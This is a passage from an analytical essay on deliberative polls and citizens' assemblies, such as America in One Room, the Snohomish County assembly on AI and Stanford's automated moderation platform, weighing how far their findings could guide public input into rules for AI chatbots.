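In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) tracked opinions over time by averaging each person's ratings of the 26 polarised proposals into one policy score. They first reversed ratings where necessary so that 10 was always the conservative end. Someone who gave 8 to repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Republicans opposed, would keep the 8. If she gave 3 to a $15 minimum wage, a Democratic proposal, the 3 would become a 7, and her score on those two items would be 7.5.

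Over the weekend, the average score moved significantly to the left on four of the five subjects and to the right on the economy. The overall score moved left. By July 2020, it had moved most of the way back. The remaining difference from the starting point was statistically significant, but the control group had also moved a little in those ten months. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that, compared with the control group, the long-term effect appears to "wash out".

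*The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a brief on the same paper from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), describes the remaining difference from the control group as significant but small. The paper is the better source, but both show that little of the effect remained. Feelings towards the other party had also mostly reverted, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022).

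However, the score averages views on 26 proposals, and the weekend had moved opinion on some of them in opposite directions. If participants had kept both their new doubts about the newborns' bond and their new sympathy for immigrants, the two changes would partly cancel out in the score. The result is therefore good evidence that participants did not remain further to the left overall, but weaker evidence that every individual change disappeared.

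Political engagement lasted better. Ten months later, participants were more likely than controls to think that their political opinions were "worth listening to", and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not known this any better at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterwards. They also followed the election campaign more closely. In October 2020, 91 per cent of them intended to vote, compared with 86 per cent of controls. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* page, 463 participants and 710 controls answered an election follow-up, so most people stayed in the study.

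Participants planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points among controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to a "civic awakening", in which the weekend made people more attentive and confident, and they then voted more in line with their policy views.

However, their estimates explain only a small part of the gap. The leftward shift over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the two groups is equivalent to about 12 people in every hundred switching from Trump to Biden. Fishkin and colleagues also built a statistical model of how controls voted, based on their characteristics and their opinions before the event. The model predicted most participants' votes well, and its errors were mainly for people whose policy scores had started a little left of centre. Part of the gap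 may therefore be due to differences between the participants and the controls more than to the event in Dallas.

### Three months after a poll on voting rules

A later poll in the same series was more encouraging. In June 2023, a national sample considered reforms to American democracy, such as ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023), a press release from the research organisation that recruited the sample, reports nearly 600 participants and 76 proposals. Participants met by video with an automated moderator, as in the organisers' 2021 poll on climate and energy. They each deliberated for 12 hours, according to CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*.

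The organisers surveyed more than 500 participants again about three months later. In its summary of the *America in One Room* follow-up study, Helena says that the changes of opinion "largely persist". The table shows the percentage who held each view; the last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the original change that remained.

| View | Before | After | Three months later | Change remaining |
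|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions after prison | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 75 | 92 | 85 | 59% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
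| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |

About half of each of the larger shifts survived, while two small ones survived whole. "Largely persist" is a generous description of that.

Helena also says that its summary includes only policy changes that were still significant after three months, compared with the control group, so it leaves out any proposal on which opinion fully reverted. Participants considered 76 proposals, and with that many comparisons about four would look significant by chance alone. The summary is therefore decent evidence that some changes last three months, but it can't show how much of a typical change lasts that long.

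Most of Helena's figures closely match those NORC published in August 2023. NORC put support for restoring felons' voting rights after the event at 67 per cent, compared with Helena's 65, and agreement that everyone should be able to vote at 91 per cent, compared with Helena's 92. Differences of this size could easily arise if Helena recalculated the results for the people who answered the third survey.

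NORC reported that support for online voter registration rose from 45 to 65 per cent, but Helena says it rose to 56. People dropping out can't easily explain the difference. If 65 per cent of 600 people supported the proposal and only 56 per cent of the 500 who stayed did, the 100 who left would have to include 110 supporters. Weighting could change that sum somewhat, but a slip seems more likely, because NORC gives 56 per cent as the support for automatic registration, a neighbouring proposal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* page lists Helena as both an organiser and a funder of the project, which is another reason to prefer the detailed tables to the summary.

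The two follow-ups differ in too many ways besides timing to establish that changes in opinion fade somewhere between three and ten months. One tracked average opinion across 26 polarised proposals through a bitter election campaign, while the other reported selected results on voting rules in a quieter period. Helena suggests that people hold on to views about the basic workings of democracy. A more important reason may be that participants' parties and favourite news channels said little about ballot audits afterwards, so nothing pulled them back to their earlier views. If so, opinions on how a chatbot should behave might last fairly well for as long as politicians ignore the subject.

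### The view while the arguments are fresh

Fishkin and colleagues consider the result valid even though participants later returned to their old opinions. In their view, a consultation should find out what people think "when the issues are fresh" and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and media. Similarly, a court takes the jurors' verdict at the end of the trial and doesn't ask them to confirm it the following year.

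This is a good reply if people forgot why they changed their minds, because forgetting a reason doesn't show that it was wrong. But people may also change back because they have since heard a better argument on the other side, which would be a reason to trust the later view. Or the original change may have come from the atmosphere of the event, as Sanders suspected at Europolis, and worn off after they left. We can't tell from the follow-up surveys which of these happened. Researchers could give former participants the briefing again and see whether they return to the views they held at the end of the weekend.

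The timing of the measurement already matters in AI research. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a benchmark for chatbots' influence on people's views. A benchmark based on opinions measured on Sunday afternoon in Dallas would differ a good deal from one based on opinions measured the following July.

AI rules also differ from jury verdicts in ways that weaken the reply. A verdict settles one case, but a rule about what a chatbot will discuss applies every day until somebody changes it. OpenAI's Model Spec can also run about three months ahead of its models. If shifts in opinion on AI faded as fast as the larger shifts in the democratic reform poll, half the change could be gone within that time. The participants might then be annoyed by a rule they had recommended.

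That would be awkward but not absurd, since people often make a decision when they are thinking carefully and bind themselves to it because they know they will think less carefully later, as when they sign up for a pension. But in AI, the arguments go out of date. Suppose participants decide that chatbots should not suggest drug doses because they make too many mistakes. A year later, the models may make far fewer. The conclusion would then be out of date even if every participant still believed it, so a developer would need to consult people again whether or not opinions persist.

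The other difficulty is that participants' views can move away from the public's. In Dallas, support among all participants for sending undocumented immigrants home fell from 45 to 25 per cent, but the country's opinion did not move with it. A developer who follows a deliberating sample may give its users a rule that most of them dislike, on the grounds that they would accept it after a weekend on the question. That may be true, but users cannot check it, and telling them they would agree if they were better informed is unlikely to win them over.

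This is more serious for a fixed rule than for a default, such as a chatbot's moral warnings, which people can switch off if they dislike it. If a rule protects other people, for instance by stopping a chatbot from helping someone stalk a former partner, its popularity among users is not all that matters, and the reasons that persuaded the participants count for more. A developer relying on those reasons should publish them with the rule, so that people who never deliberated can at least judge the arguments. It should also publish the figures from before the deliberation, which show how far the participants have moved away from everyone else.

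### Whether opinions follow the better arguments

Asking people for their views while the arguments are fresh makes sense only if the arguments helped shape those views. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) look for signs of this in three online deliberative polls.

Their first measure is what they call opinion mixing, the extent to which deliberation changes who is more favourable than whom. If people were only drifting along with the crowd, they might all shift together and stay in the same order. The measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of participants:

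τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion and 4, 7 and 6 afterwards. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If all three had moved up by the same amount, however large, τ would be 1. A lower τ therefore means more mixing in how people rank relative to one another.

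Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two polls that Meta held with Stanford, one in 2022 on virtual worlds and one in 2023 on generative AI. In the 2022 poll, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. In the 2023 poll, the median across 44 questions was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. Participants mixed more than controls on 97 per cent of the questions in the first poll and 93 per cent in the second.

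The effect is consistent but small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 65 per cent of pairs kept their order, and a τ of 0.248 means that about 62 per cent did. Most of the reshuffling occurred even among people who had only answered the same questionnaire twice, presumably because many had no firm opinion. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects genuine reconsideration. It is evidence against everyone having simply drifted the same way. But careless answers from tired people would also lower τ, and τ doesn't show why anyone moved.

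Transcripts from a third poll, held in 2021 with 38 US colleges and universities, give more direct evidence about the arguments. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored 6,232 statements from 116 small groups from 1 to 5 on both justification and novelty. A newer version of GPT-4 judged whether each statement opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2). The researchers compared these scores with the changes in each group's average opinion, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

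Where the average statement was one step more supportive, opinion moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal, or about 2.1 points if the justification score was also one point above average. Novelty made no detectable difference. The discussion could look more influential than it was if speakers had changed their minds while reading the briefing and then argued for their new view. That explanation works less well for people who said nothing about the proposal under discussion, and among them one step more support still went with a shift of 1.2 points.

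Some doubt remains about whether participants persuaded one another, since this poll had no control group and nobody varied the arguments at random. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* offers some support. It reports an experiment on US fiscal policy that assigned participants to discussion groups at random and examined how each group's make-up affected their views. The results showed people persuading one another and did not fit the common laboratory finding that groups drift towards extremes. Persuasion by other participants therefore seems to be real, although people can persuade one another with bad arguments.

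The study by Goyal and colleagues is less reassuring about the quality of the arguments than its wording suggests. The score for justification depended on whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A story about a cousin whom a chatbot misdiagnosed would therefore score higher than a careful argument without an example, however rare such cases are. The study found that people move further when speakers illustrate their points, which doesn't show that they move towards the better-reasoned side. In Dallas, groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers during the discussions, and an organiser who expects persuasive anecdotes about AI would do well to copy that.

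## The Snohomish County assembly on AI: what three weekends allow

In the spring of 2026, residents of Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, met over three weekends to advise the county council on how local government should use AI. The organisers called this a civic assembly, an American name for a citizens' assembly. Unlike participants in the Dallas poll, who rated proposals written by that poll's organisers, the residents wrote their own recommendations. They approved 35 of the more than 50 they proposed. The assembly considered a county's use of AI rather than a model's behaviour, but some of the recommendations would suit an AI developer just as well, such as telling people immediately that they are talking to a machine.

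### From 15,000 letters to 29 voters

Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, mailed letters to 15,000 random addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. It drew 40 people by lot from those who replied, to match the county's 870,000 residents on age, gender, race and location. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 people came on the first day and that 29 stayed to the end.

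New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for an event about the assembly, reports that 40 residents put in more than 1,000 hours of work between them, or just over 25 hours each. The organisers' figure, in the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*, is roughly 40 hours each. The two accounts agree if the 1,000 hours are a rounded total for the 29 people who finished, since 29 people working 40 hours each make 1,160. A member who stayed to the end therefore spent about 40 hours over six days on one subject, compared with three hours per subject in Dallas.

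The first weekend began on 2 May. Members questioned specialists in technology, law and government, and went through a list of AI tools the county already used. One was Cora, a program that helps 911 operators decide what to ask a caller. Several members were dismayed by the length of the list, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, including one of a caller trying to report a heart attack to an obtuse automated operator. They then wrote proposals, posted them on the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. On the last weekend, 6 and 7 June, they edited the text on monitors at their tables and voted.

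A recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass, or 24 votes if all 29 people voted. One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments, got 79 per cent, which would be 23 votes, one too few. Another 29 residents drawn in the same way could easily have passed it, so a council member should treat 79 per cent and 83 per cent (24 votes) as the same result. The final report helps a little by also listing the proposals that won a majority but fell short of the threshold.

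Members voted anonymously on their phones, but they could watch the count in real time. A member who sees a proposal just below 80 per cent may vote differently from one who can't see the count. Civic Genius could have avoided this by hiding the totals until voting closed.

The council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use the process. According to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, the Herald, the council was expected to explain which proposals it would carry out and why. In July 2026, the council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but recognition commits it to very little. Councilmember Jared Mead, who co-sponsored the resolution behind the assembly, expected that the council would not be able to adopt everything but hoped to pass as much as possible (Sanford,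 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*).

Some members said the weekends had changed their views. A software engineer who had arrived keen on efficiency began to think more about social effects, and a self-described Luddite who had hoped to stop the county using AI came to see its value for translation. These accounts to reporters are much weaker evidence than the comparison groups at Ireland's 2011 pilot assembly provided. Many of the people describing the event also took part in it. The KNKX reporter spoke to the members about earlier stories on ChatGPT in city halls, and Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive addressed them as an expert, supported Barrett and Greene's article. The organisers planned an independent evaluation, which should be more informative.

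### Writing the options instead of rating them

Organisers of a deliberative poll have to fix the questions in advance because they ask them in the same words before and after the deliberation. Participants can therefore reject every option but can't add one. The Snohomish members added options of their own, including a recommendation that when an algorithm's result harms a resident, a county employee must check it by hand and offer an appeal. A poll could have measured support for that rule only if someone had thought of it before the questions were set.

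Framing options takes time because people must first learn what the county does and what the tools are for. They also need a chance to go back to the experts, since many questions occur to people only after they have talked a subject over. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss built this into its timetable. The agenda in its *Meeting 24-25 September* gave one short presentation nearly an hour: 20 minutes for a talk and a video, 20 for private discussion at the tables and 15 for questions. Holding several meetings also lets organisers add topics that members ask for, which a poll held over a single weekend can't do. The Irish members asked for a session on the rights of nature, the idea that a river or forest can hold legal rights, and the organisers added it to a later meeting.

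The members then have to agree on wording that 80 per cent of the room will accept. One Snohomish group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent. Members also argued over whether employees should have to disclose that AI had written an email or be barred from using it for emails. In a survey, each member could have ticked a box on these questions without having to reach agreement with the others.

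Even forty hours left little time for each proposal. If the last weekend took a third of the time, members had at most about 16 minutes to edit and vote on each of more than 50 proposals, compared with just under ten minutes of discussion in Dallas. Most of the extra hours went into learning and writing. An organiser who wants longer debate on each proposal may do better to ask for fewer proposals than to add another weekend.

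The organisers also limited what members could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental impact of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on it in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the group had to concentrate on what the county controls. That is a fair reason to limit the discussion, but it means members developed their options within a question the organisers had already framed.

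A more serious gap was that no county employee spoke to the assembly, so members wrote rules for offices they had no chance to ask about. The county's communications director said this was to protect the independence of the process. But independence requires only that the county not run the assembly or choose its conclusions, and members could have questioned the staff who use the tools without the county doing either.

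### Where the four-day minimum comes from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends that an assembly meet in person for at least four full days unless its organisers can justify less. In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, Chwalisz explains that most policy problems are complex and that people need time to learn about them, weigh the evidence and develop recommendations. She also recommends leaving time between meetings for members to read and reflect alone. Snohomish County comfortably met this standard, with six days spread over five weeks. A typical deliberative poll would fall short of it.

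The minimum is based on practice. The OECD compared existing guidelines, drew on its records of close to 300 processes, took advice from practitioners and held a three-week public consultation. It didn't randomly assign some assemblies two days and others six, so this evidence can't show what the fourth day adds. Several of the practitioners belong to organisations that run assemblies. They probably know better than anyone when members run out of time, but they also have a reason to favour long events. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* builds on the same principles but adds no independent support, because DemocracyNext's founders also developed the OECD's work.

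A proper test would need many assemblies, not just many people, because members of an assembly influence each other. Organisers could draw twelve groups by lot, give them all the same question and experts, and randomly assign six groups to meet for two days and the other six for six days. If the short assemblies reached much the same recommendations as the long ones, the extra days would be hard to justify. If the short assemblies disagreed with each other far more than the long ones did, the extra days would be making the results more repeatable.

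The Irish assembly went well beyond the minimum. Its 99 members met for eleven days between May 2022 and January 2023, over an opening day and five full weekends, with an optional field trip as well. Its chair, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026), recalls in *Reflections from the Chair* that two people who had chaired earlier assemblies stressed to her that she should allow enough time for an issue. She concludes that people given time, space and clear evidence can make decisions that are "sometimes surprising, revelatory and transformative". She is not a neutral witness, since she has defended the assembly in public ever since, and her account doesn't separate the effect of time from that of the evidence or the company of other members.

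Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss still ran short of time. Their final meeting was added because they wanted longer to consider particular recommendations, according to the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. At that meeting they agreed the wording of almost 100 recommendations. The assembly made 159 in all, or about 14 for each of its eleven days. It had nearly twice as many days as the Snohomish assembly but less time for each recommendation, because the Snohomish members considered only eight or nine a day.

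They managed this partly because the chair and her staff wrote first drafts from summaries of the discussions, and the members then revised those drafts. This saves many hours but gives considerable influence to whoever writes the summaries. In 2024 the Irish government supported all but ten of the recommendations.

### Values for the members, measurements for the experts

DemocracyNext recommends assemblies for complex policy problems as well as dilemmas about values, with examples ranging from abortion to clean energy. The case for them is strongest when the question is what people care about or how much risk they will accept. Engineers have no special authority on such questions, and a group chosen by lot includes some of the people the answer will affect. The group has no comparable advantage in estimating how often a system fails.

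The proposed limit on errors shows why the two kinds of question need separating. Suppose a county buys a system that flags emergency calls that may be heart attacks, and 30 in every 1,000 calls are heart attacks. A system that never flagged anything would miss every heart attack but be wrong only 3 per cent of the time, which would pass even the strict 5 per cent limit. An engineer would spot this quickly and count missed heart attacks and false alarms separately. But each false alarm may send an ambulance away from somebody else who needs it, so the residents should decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional heart attack caught.

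In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate. Experts make value judgements when they choose what to measure, and members can't say what risk is acceptable until they know what they would have to give up to reduce it. The two groups need to go back and forth, with members saying what matters, experts working out what that would require, and members revising their answer. This need for revision is a better reason to hold several weekends than the complexity of the subject alone. The Snohomish members wanted to make the arrangement permanent through an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

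However, values stated too generally are of little use. The one recommendation that every voter supported was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, after weighing the scale of the problem and considerations such as accuracy and accountability. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, even at the companies that sell the tools. When a proposal needs 80 per cent of the vote, its sponsors have a reason to soften it until few people object, which leaves the difficult trade-off to the staff who apply it.

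Hélène Landemore proposes a global assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. It would face both value questions and technical ones. Whether to risk a catastrophe to get new medicines some years sooner is a value judgement, and it concerns people who have never used a chatbot. Experts disagree widely on the technical questions of how likely the catastrophe is and whether slowing down would prevent it. Without settling that disagreement, the members could say what level of risk would justify a slowdown and who should have to prove that the risk is lower.

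Getting anyone to act on the answer would be harder. If 40 seats were allocated by population, about seven would go to India, seven to China and two to the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. A council had at least agreed in advance to receive the Snohomish members' report. An assembly independent of every government would need to find a body that had power over AI companies and was willing to listen.

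### Cost, drop-out and delay

Five foundations paid for the Snohomish assembly. Members received $500 each, or about $12.50 an hour, which comes to $14,500 for the 29 who finished. The funding also had to cover eight facilitators, childcare and the mailing.

The assembly also took 1,160 hours of its members' time, enough for nearly 7,000 people to answer a ten-minute survey. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 18 for 29 people. For a developer that wants to know how many people hate automated phone calls, the survey is plainly the better choice. But the survey would not have produced the assembly's rule on appeals. An assembly can draft the options, and a large survey can then measure support for them.

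Eleven of the 40 people selected did not finish, but eight of them never started, and organisers can guard against that by inviting reserves. Only three of the 32 who started dropped out. The people who never answered the letter are a bigger worry than drop-out. Rhodes volunteered because she is "very against AI", and people with no strong feelings about it were probably less likely to reply. Balancing the group by age and race doesn't correct for this. Chwalisz also allows balancing by attitude, which would take only a question or two on the reply form.

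Delay is the hardest objection for an AI developer to dismiss. A year passed between the council's vote and the final report, about four times as long as OpenAI usually plans ahead in its Model Spec. But the meetings took five weeks, and the organisers did not plan to send invitations until February. A permanent assembly, like the one in the German-speaking region of Belgium, would avoid much of that wait. Value judgements should also go out of date more slowly than technical ones. After a year of progress in AI, a 5 per cent limit on errors might look absurdly lax, but residents' views on how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one heart attack would probably be much the same.

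## Facilitation by rules, software and a chatbot: three studies

The Snohomish assembly needed eight facilitators for about 30 people. A deliberative poll needs only one moderator per small group, but a developer that wanted 10,000 people to discuss its rules at the same time, in groups of ten, would still have to train 1,000 moderators. Software that could do the job would remove much of that cost, but whether it can depends on what a moderator contributes.

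### What moderators do and what can go wrong in small groups

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, summarise a one-page version of the guidance for moderators of deliberative polls. Moderators should not express opinions, add outside information, correct false statements, call for a show of hands or press the group to agree. They should encourage everyone to talk, bring out both sides of the question and otherwise intervene as little as possible. The rule against correcting false statements stops the moderator from becoming the group's authority on the facts, but it makes sense only if participants can check the facts elsewhere, as they could with the fact-checkers in Dallas.

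Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls for three harmful effects that social pressure can have on small groups: convergence for the sake of agreement, drift to extremes and domination by the socially advantaged. The table shows the average size of each change and how often it occurred. Opinions are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative size means that groups on average moved in the opposite direction.

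| Possible distortion | What it measures | Share of cases | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Fall in the spread (standard deviation) of the group's opinions | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Drift to extremes | Movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | Movement of the group's average towards the men's starting average | 46.4% | 0.008 |
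| Domination by the better educated | The same, for members with more education | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by the better off | The same, for members with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |

A group's average nearly always moves one way or the other, so we would expect a share of roughly half if men or richer members had no special influence. Convergence is more common than that, but the 0.013 in the table is a small amount. In a group of 20 with widely spread opinions, two people who each moved a tenth of the scale towards the average would produce slightly more.

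Domination here means influence on opinions, not speaking time. A man who talks for half the session and persuades nobody doesn't count as dominating, even though he has wasted everyone's time and may have kept better arguments from being heard.

Luskin and colleagues credit the design of deliberative polls for these results, especially the random mix of people in each group, the lack of a joint decision and the advice to participants not to announce which option they favour. This is plausible, but all 21 polls followed the same general design and had moderated groups, so the study can't show which feature kept the distortions small or whether the moderators made any difference. Researchers would have to change one rule and keep the rest to find out.

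### Geneva: one change to the opening instruction

In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. Just over half the students were Swiss, and the rest were foreigners. The students had no briefing materials or experts, so the experiment comes closer than most to isolating the effect of discussion.

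The researchers randomly assigned students to procedures and formed 12 groups of nine to eleven people, four for each procedure. The moderators did nothing except manage requests to speak, and each group talked for about 75 minutes. Only the instructions about taking a position differed:

- In the "position taken" groups, everyone began by stating a position and justifying it.
- In the "no position taken" groups, people only introduced themselves at the start.
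- In the "reflection first" groups, people began with the values, principles and facts that might matter, and took a position after about 40 minutes.

Students rated their support for foreigners' political rights from 0 to 10 before and after. The average at the start was 6.3.

| Result | Position taken | Reflection first | No position taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change in support | +0.02 | +0.07 | −1.37 |
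| Gross change in support | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| Gain on an index of 11 factual questions | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02, not significant |
| Contributions with a relevant fact or consideration | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Contributions with no real content | 7% | 15% | 16% |
| Effect of the other members' starting opinion | 0.17, not significant | 0.49, not significant | 1.14 |

The groups that took no position at the start changed their opinions most. They also showed no detectable learning and argued worse than the groups that began with positions, and their members were strongly influenced by whoever else happened to be in the room. The last row of the table measures that influence. For each student, the researchers took the median starting opinion of the other members and estimated

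change in the student's opinion = 1.14 × others' median opinion − 8.83

A student whose fellow group members had a median of 6 would become about 2 points less favourable to foreigners' rights. If the median were 9, the same student would become about 1.4 points more favourable. Group assignment could therefore make a difference of more than three points on a ten-point scale. An organiser who repeated the exercise with a new sample might get a quite different result, so it would fail one of the stability tests even though opinion had changed a lot.

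Baccaro and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off between opinion change and good argument, but their evidence for a general trade-off is thin. Each procedure had only four groups, so the estimate of group influence depends largely on who was in them. The difference in learning between the first and last columns could easily be chance. The "reflection first" groups also fit the pattern badly, because by two of the main measures they argued no better than the "no position taken" groups, yet their opinions moved much less. Some of the gross change in every column is probably noise, which can't be separated out because no control group answered the questions twice without talking.

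They also fault the "no position taken" groups because opinion there turned against foreigners' rights, which most political philosophers support for long-term residents. This isn't a good reason to distrust the change, because organisers who already know which answer is right have little need to ask anybody.

A narrower and much safer conclusion is that a large change of opinion does not prove that deliberation went well, since participants can change their views while learning little and following the people around them. An AI developer should therefore want more evidence than a 15-point shift in public opinion on its chatbot before concluding that a discussion went well.

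In the Geneva study, the groups whose members announced their opinions at the start showed the least group influence, which seems to contradict the advice to keep people from announcing their opinions. But after a show of hands halfway through, everyone knows what the majority thinks and feels encouraged to join it. In an opening round, people commit themselves and give reasons before they know where the majority lies, which probably makes them less likely to change their minds, whether for good reasons or bad ones. A private questionnaire beforehand doesn't seem to give the same protection, because the students in all three procedures filled one in.

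### Stanford's automated moderator

Software can easily replace a moderator who only manages requests to speak. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-meeting system that researchers built for deliberative polls, does more than that and is designed to follow most of the guidance for human moderators. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, and it works best with groups of 8 to 15.

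Participants start with their microphones off. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and gets 45 seconds, with a countdown on the screen. If somebody else is speaking, they join a queue that everyone can see. A participant can interrupt for 15 seconds, for instance to say that the sound has failed, and the speaker's clock pauses meanwhile. Speakers who want another turn go to the back of the queue.

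If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole group. If one person has been silent for about three minutes, it sends that person a private message. Some of these messages ask about whichever argument in the briefing the group has discussed least, so they help balance coverage of the arguments as well as speaking time. Prompting people privately is an advantage over a human moderator, who usually has to single out a quiet person in front of everybody.

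The group also controls the agenda. Any member can call a vote to move to the next topic, and the vote passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two. The software reminds people of this option as time runs short. It ends most discussions when they reach 120 per cent of their allotted time, and the last one at 100 per cent.

The poll's organisers call it "AI-assisted", but the AI only transcribes the discussion, tracks which arguments have come up and flags abusive language. The software replaces the moderator in each room, while a few human supervisors watch the groups and decide whether to mute or remove anyone.

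A 45-second turn allows about 110 words, which suits a single point better than an argument with several steps. If ten people shared the time equally, each would wait almost seven minutes between full turns, so even those who took their fair share would pass the three-minute mark. If only three members respond to a vote on moving on, two of them can end the discussion for everyone.

The designers also tested a version of the queue that gave some people priority to even out participation. It was slightly more equal, but they dropped it because participants preferred a queue they could understand. That seems reasonable, though an organiser who worried most about domination might prefer the priority version.

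### The 2021 climate poll

In September 2021, the platform hosted a deliberative poll on climate and energy, with a national sample of 962 Americans in 104 small groups. A control group of 661 answered the same questions without deliberating. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report that participants' views changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions. Participants spent about five hours in their small groups, or just over four minutes per question.

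Almost all the changes in opinion favoured doing more about climate change. On many questions, Republican support for action rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats, who already supported most of the proposals, became more willing to include new nuclear plants. But most Republicans remained wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

To compare participants with the control group, Fishkin and colleagues picked 27 questions on which at least 15 per cent of each party started at opposite extremes. Participants' opinions changed significantly more than the controls' on 22 of them. The researchers also averaged each person's 27 answers into a score from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 (least favourable). They estimated that deliberation moved a person who started at 8 about 1.1 points towards climate action, relative to a similar person in the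 control group. For someone who started at 2, the effect was only about 0.1.

The parties therefore moved closer mainly because Republicans shifted. They may have shifted because they heard good arguments that were new to them, or because the briefing materials and experts leaned towards action, although the organisers say they balanced both. People who came to believe more strongly that, for example, human activity causes rising temperatures also tended to shift further on policy. That pattern could result from sound evidence or from slanted evidence that people believed.

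The organisers surveyed both groups again a year later, shortly before the 2022 elections to Congress. Their analysis of this survey focuses on voting, so it doesn't show whether the changes in policy opinion lasted. Participants who considered climate an important issue were much more likely than other participants to want the Democrats to control Congress, while among controls the importance of climate made hardly any difference. The two groups did not differ in this way on crime or the state of democracy, which the poll had not covered. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation had created more "deliberative voters", who connect their views on policy to their vote.

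This result is weaker than it sounds because people rated the importance of climate a year after the event, and the event may have changed who considered it important. Participants and controls who gave the same rating may therefore already have differed before the event. The researchers also estimated how much deliberation had raised these ratings by increasing people's knowledge, beliefs and worry. The largest of these effects was about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

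We can't tell from the poll whether the software moderated as well as a person would have, because the control group did not deliberate. Participants rated the platform as highly as participants at earlier events had rated human moderators, but those ratings may reflect how much people enjoyed the discussion rather than how well it was moderated.

Comparing moderators directly requires assigning people to them at random. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment in Finland that did this with 671 people, who discussed drug policy and fuel taxes. Some had a human moderator, either face to face or on Zoom, and the rest used the Stanford platform. All of them received the same kind of briefing and could put questions to experts. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions, and that the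 findings mostly held in an experiment in Nepal that used a simpler, audio-only version of the platform.

This is encouraging for developers, because adding automated moderators costs much less than adding human ones. But with around 220 people in each condition, the experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is almost as large as the biggest effects of the entire two-day event in Tanzania. The Geneva results are another reason for caution, because discussions of very different quality can lead to similar shifts in opinion. Comparing learning, argument and group influence would be a better test of the moderator.

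### Seven minutes with a chatbot before the discussion

The Stanford software controls how people talk but doesn't guide their reasoning. A chatbot could instead help each person think before the group meets, as a guided form of what Goodin calls "deliberation within". This would also address a weakness that Baccaro and colleagues suspected in their "reflection first" procedure, which was that just asking people to reflect doesn't engage them enough.

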